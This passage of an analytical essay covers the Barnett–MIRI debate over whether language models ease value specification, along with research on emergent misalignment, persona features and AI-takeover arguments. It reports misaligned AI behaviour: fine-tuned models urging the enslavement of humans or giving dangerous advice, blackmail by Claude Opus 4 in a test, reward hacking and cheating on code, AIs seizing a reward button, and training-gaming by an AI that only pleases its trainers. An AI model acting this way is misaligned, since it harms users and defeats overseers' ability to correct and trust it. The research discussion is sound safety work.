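Barnett distinguished understanding human values from *value identification*, which means specifying a function that separates valuable outcomes from others. A machine might understand values perfectly without providing such a function, because it could lie or stay silent when asked. Value identification requires judgements that people can see and use, for instance by feeding them into another system that searches for the best outcome.

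Barnett held that MIRI had described two hard tasks: specifying a function that reflected human values, and building an AI that reliably pursued it. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to completing the first, because it answered ethical questions about as well as an average person and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally asked. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate "human value function". He argued that if the first task was easier than expected, the whole problem was too, even if the second task was as hard as ever. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values.

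He cited MIRI's own writing to support his account of its views. In his paper on value learning, Soares warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". An Arbital entry described a hypothetical function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its value. According to the entry, as of 2017 critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal for learning such a function. In his talk about Mickey Mouse's broom, Soares drew one arrow for specifying an AI's objective and another for making the AI pursue it, and said the critical work included both.

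Barnett also reread Bensinger's essay about the genie that knows but doesn't care, which people often cited to show that MIRI had worried only about whether an AI would care about human values. He pointed out that a better function would have prevented the disaster the essay describes, so the essay is partly about value identification.

This is a fair reading of the essay, and the quotations show that MIRI considered the first task hard, but not how much of the total difficulty MIRI assigned to it. Barnett himself quotes a later remark by Soares that pointing a powerful AI at anything at all had always seemed to him to be the "lion's share" of the problem.

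Barnett expected some readers to object that an average person's moral judgement is too low a standard. He replied that Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building refers to the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. Yudkowsky had also written that he was not asking for perfect values, only for an AI that would not kill nearly everyone.

### Prediction and preference

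Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the machine's preferences, and nobody had a reliable way to put anything there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine if anyone could build one, but they don't solve the problem that prevents anyone from building it.

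Barnett replied that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was answering. Another participant, suggesting what remained of the disagreement, said that with GPT-4 available, a programmer could refer to human values in a single line of code telling the AI to ask the model what is good. Someone objected that a line telling the AI to phone a random stranger would be just as short, and that nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others answered that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI and give the model everything the AI knows. These differences make the model a much better adviser, but the AI still has to follow its advice.

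One commenter argued that a better model of the world makes every goal shorter to describe, including bad ones, so the length of the intended goal matters only relative to that of its rivals. Suppose a weak model needs 1,000 extra bits to specify "what people value" and 990 to specify "what people approve of", while a strong model needs only 30 and 20. If training favours shorter goals by a factor of two per bit, it favours approval by 2^10, or about 1,000 to one, in both models. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real gap or even shown which goal is shorter. But the example shows why a model can understand values better without becoming more likely to adopt them.

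Bensinger gave a different reason for expecting beliefs to be easier to get right than preferences, saying that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A machine that reasons badly about chemistry will make bad predictions and probably reason badly about other subjects too, but one that cares less about people may predict just as well as one that cares more.

A commenter objected that training can supply the missing correction, since developers can penalise cruelty as heavily as errors in arithmetic. Bensinger replied by describing an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi but has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. If it makes diamonds to please them, training will not favour an AI that really wants diamonds over this one. He added that an AI with half of human values is under no extra pressure to acquire the other half. The commenter disagreed, arguing that training goes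 on to correct finer mistakes, such as when a model that has learned a crude rule against lying applies it in cases where lying is justified. Both have a point, since training does correct conduct, but only conduct that the trainers see and judge correctly, and human raters often fail to penalise a well-written falsehood.

### Answering questions and surviving a search

Soares found Barnett's argument hard to follow at first. He thought Barnett might be impressed that GPT-4 knew what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part was singling out things that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does would not do that.

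A model's ratings can agree with people's nearly all the time and still be dangerous to maximise. Suppose they match a careful person's except for one plan in 10,000, which the model wrongly rates as superb. Someone comparing ten plans will almost never encounter one. An AI that searches ten million plans for the highest rating will find about 1,000 of them and will probably pick one. Gao and colleagues measured results getting worse in this way as they selected more strongly for a reward model's approval.

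Barnett asked whether ordinary people could do what Soares was demanding. Soares said they could not do it directly, or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligence. But he said careful enough people could do it indirectly, for example by telling an AI to work out what they would want after much more thought. He did not trust GPT-4's successors to replace those people, because small flaws in a model of how humans reflect could lead to very different futures.

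Barnett wanted a prediction that later models could refute. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text written no later than 1990 would not come up with such an indirect method when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that the prediction was only loosely related to the ability they were discussing.

In a later exchange under the essay about the burning building, Yudkowsky argued that no one can connect a function directly to an AI, because something physical has to calculate it. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may also get a high score by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, partly because judging work is usually easier than producing it and partly because supervisors could use other AI tools to help them. By this point the dispute had moved from what MIRI believed in 2017 to how well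 supervision would work.

They also disagreed about the broom. Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's accounts of the example, said it illustrated a gap in theory, since nobody could write down a simple formal description of a powerful optimiser that fills the bucket and then stops. He said it was never a forecast that machines would struggle to fill a bucket. Another participant remembered MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do a simple task without its trying to take over the world, and thought GPT-4 was a general-purpose AI that did simple tasks. Soares's talk supports Bensinger to some extent, because it refers to systems that are "sufficiently good at modeling their environment". GPT-4 may not have met that condition, but MIRI had not said how to recognise a system that did.

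### Two meanings of "human values"

Part of the confusion came from the phrase "human values", which one commenter noticed people were using in two ways. Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what matters to them or what they would do in a given situation. MIRI meant something closer to what people would endorse after learning more and thinking for much longer. Yudkowsky calls a version of this second idea *coherent extrapolated volition*.

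The moral opinions people hold can differ greatly from those they might come to hold. A survey of free citizens in ancient Athens would have found broad support for slavery, and a machine could have reported their opinions accurately without working out how they might have come to reject it. GPT-4 could describe people's present moral opinions well, but that is weak evidence that it could discover moral ideas nobody had yet thought of.

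*Magical Categories* fits the second meaning. In a passage the commenter quoted, Yudkowsky says that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future will bring, and would have to argue about them to decide what is good. Barnett accepted this but pointed to a more modest plan Yudkowsky had described on Arbital. Developers would first build an AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing patients, and would not need a complete theory of what is good. Yudkowsky had still expected that explaining such a task to the machine would be extremely hard, and Barnett thought GPT-4 was real progress on this. Barnett seems right, because ordinary judgement covers most of what a person means by "without killing patients".

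A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language and restated his main point. Around 2015, many people who discussed AI safety online had imagined an AI that received a specific goal, usually a formal utility function, and followed it rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models mostly do what their users mean, so he thought that worry was misguided when applied to them. This version is easier to defend, partly because it covers only how current models behave, not what would happen if someone built a powerful optimiser around one.

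### Asking a language model about tiny smiling faces

The same dispute resumed in the comments on *Magical Categories*. The reader who noticed that the chess program Stockfish now uses a neural network had said this did not affect the essay's point. The commenter TurnTrout disagreed. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that "simple little words" could convey all the desired behaviour of an AI, and TurnTrout said the words had turned out to work. He asked a language model about the tiny molecular smiley, and it gave the answer a person would give.

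Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky would have predicted this. A model trained to produce answers that people rate highly will say that a molecular smiley is not a real smile, because people rate that answer highly. Someone else pointed out that "answers people rate highly" is a complicated category. The essay had argued that training examples could not fully convey such categories, yet the model seemed to have learned this one well enough to handle an odd case.

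The essay had been on the web for years, so the model's training data may have included it, which weakens the test. Even if the data did not include it, the answer would show only that the model can classify the smiley. A model that aimed for human happiness and one that aimed for high ratings would both give that answer, so researchers need evidence about what models do when they are not answering questions about ethics.

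### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Jan Betley and colleagues provided unexpected evidence in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The trained model wrote insecure code, but it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave people, suggested violence for making quick money and gave advice that could have killed users. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

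*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two of the controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither caused the effect. The second result is more informative because the code had the same kinds of flaws, but the examples showed an assistant helping a student rather than harming an unsuspecting user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

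The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues suggested that broad misconduct is "easy to specify" because the model may already have a representation of it, which training only has to activate.

They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many simpler features. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. One feature had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the models that had received the harmful training behave better. The researchers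 called it the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The written reasoning of some of the reasoning models also mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

The misalignment appeared easy to reverse. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and on a wider set of tests some bad behaviour remained above its original level.

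Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four models whose internal workings anyone can examine. They trained each on subtly harmful advice in one of three fields and trained control models on good advice in the same fields.

| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice | Highest rate after good advice |
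|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. Strengthening a single feature in the largest model, without any harmful training, made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned.

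Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models had learned the bad character from human writing. However, training models on those documents did not reliably make them misbehave. Models did misbehave reliably when trained on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material. Stories about villains therefore seem to affect a model's behavior less than examples of an assistant answering as a villain would.

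### How far the results can be trusted

Some of the measured effect may not come from a hidden villainous persona. *Position* (2026), which argues that research describing models in human terms needs stronger evidence, reports an experiment with harmless but unusual training data. After training on odd aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned. After training on preferences for toilet humour and the like, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5 per cent). These rates are much lower than those in the table but similar to the 4 per cent that another group found after training on insecure code.

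*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct often misbehaved in quite different ways. The study tested eight models and 13 harmful training sets on about 3,200 questions covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It excluded questions on the same subject as the training and checked separately for models that had simply become less capable. Controls trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect, which supports the view that the phenomenon is real.

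The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that similar internal directions appear in separately trained models. This fits the idea of a shared bad character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Much of the pattern must therefore depend on what the model had already learned. Other researchers emphasise the intentions that the training examples imply, or the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet been able to test them against one another.

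These results give some support to Barnett's optimism. The models seem to have a general concept of bad conduct that affects their behavior in many areas, and developers can strengthen or weaken it with little effort. This is close to what Legg had hoped for in 2008. It also counts against Bensinger's claim that acquiring some human values creates no pressure to acquire the rest. In these models, good habits apparently tend to occur together, as do bad ones, and about a hundred good examples restored good conduct well beyond their own subject.

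A pessimist can cite the same experiments. GPT-4o could already judge ordinary moral questions well when Betley's team began training it, but this knowledge of what people value did not prevent 6,000 examples of bad code from changing how it behaved. The result also surprised researchers, which is worrying for anyone who has to predict the effect of much longer training. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a particular cue appears.

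The pessimist's case is strongest on reliability, while the optimist's is strongest on whether a model's moral concepts influence its behaviour at all. These experiments provide little evidence about superintelligence for either side, because the models were not pursuing long-term goals or trying to resist retraining.

### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that training selects for behaviour without determining the motives that produce it. Evolution, for example, selected for people who left descendants, and those people came to love ice cream. They argued that a mature AI's preferences would likewise be almost impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The book's online appendix lists evidence from current systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating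 on programming tasks, the flattering ChatGPT update and Grok's antisemitic statements. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this pattern if AIs had alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on the website of their company, Mechanize, that people do everything on the list. Hitler was human, and so are blackmailers, cheats and flatterers. They also said that such behaviour is rare, and that the book treats friendly behaviour as almost no evidence of friendly motives. By that reasoning, a colleague's kindness would be almost no evidence of good intentions.

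Their criticism of the evolution analogy is more substantial. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly, much as learning changes a brain. Barnett and colleagues therefore thought training resembles upbringing more than evolution, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

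The analogy with evolution seems too weak to justify near certainty. But emergent misalignment shows that direct control over every connection in a network does not make the result easy to foresee. Betley's team had full control over the training examples, yet few people reading them would have guessed that the model would start praising the enslavement of humanity.

Barnett and colleagues also complained that the book's theory makes no predictions that could be proven wrong before a superintelligence exists. Readers of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended relying on logic because some dangers might appear only in systems capable of concealing them. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that current models support the theory less than the book's appendix claims. The alternative theory of "human drives" has a similar weakness, because people have done nearly every terrible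 thing an AI might do, so it is hard to imagine misconduct that would count against it.

Whether the drives are human matters less than either side suggests. Vetter's results fit the view that models learn misconduct from human writing, but that writing includes villains, so drives learned from it can still be dangerous. Another reader of the essay pointed out that a superintelligent person with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous.

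*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a middle position, arguing that AIs with strange motives may be reliable enough for practical use, just as image classifiers can be despite making mistakes no person would make. The essay is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but it calls relying on such motives in machines smarter than people extremely dangerous and expresses the hope that developers would quickly stop doing so.

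The other main disagreement was about whether engineers could correct their mistakes as AIs became more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to win a conflict with humanity, and that those methods must then work the first time on one that could win. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period between these stages, in which AIs can resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare such an AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. On their account, OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. Users and developers could see those problems, so this record is weaker evidence that the same approach would work on an AI able to hide its faults.
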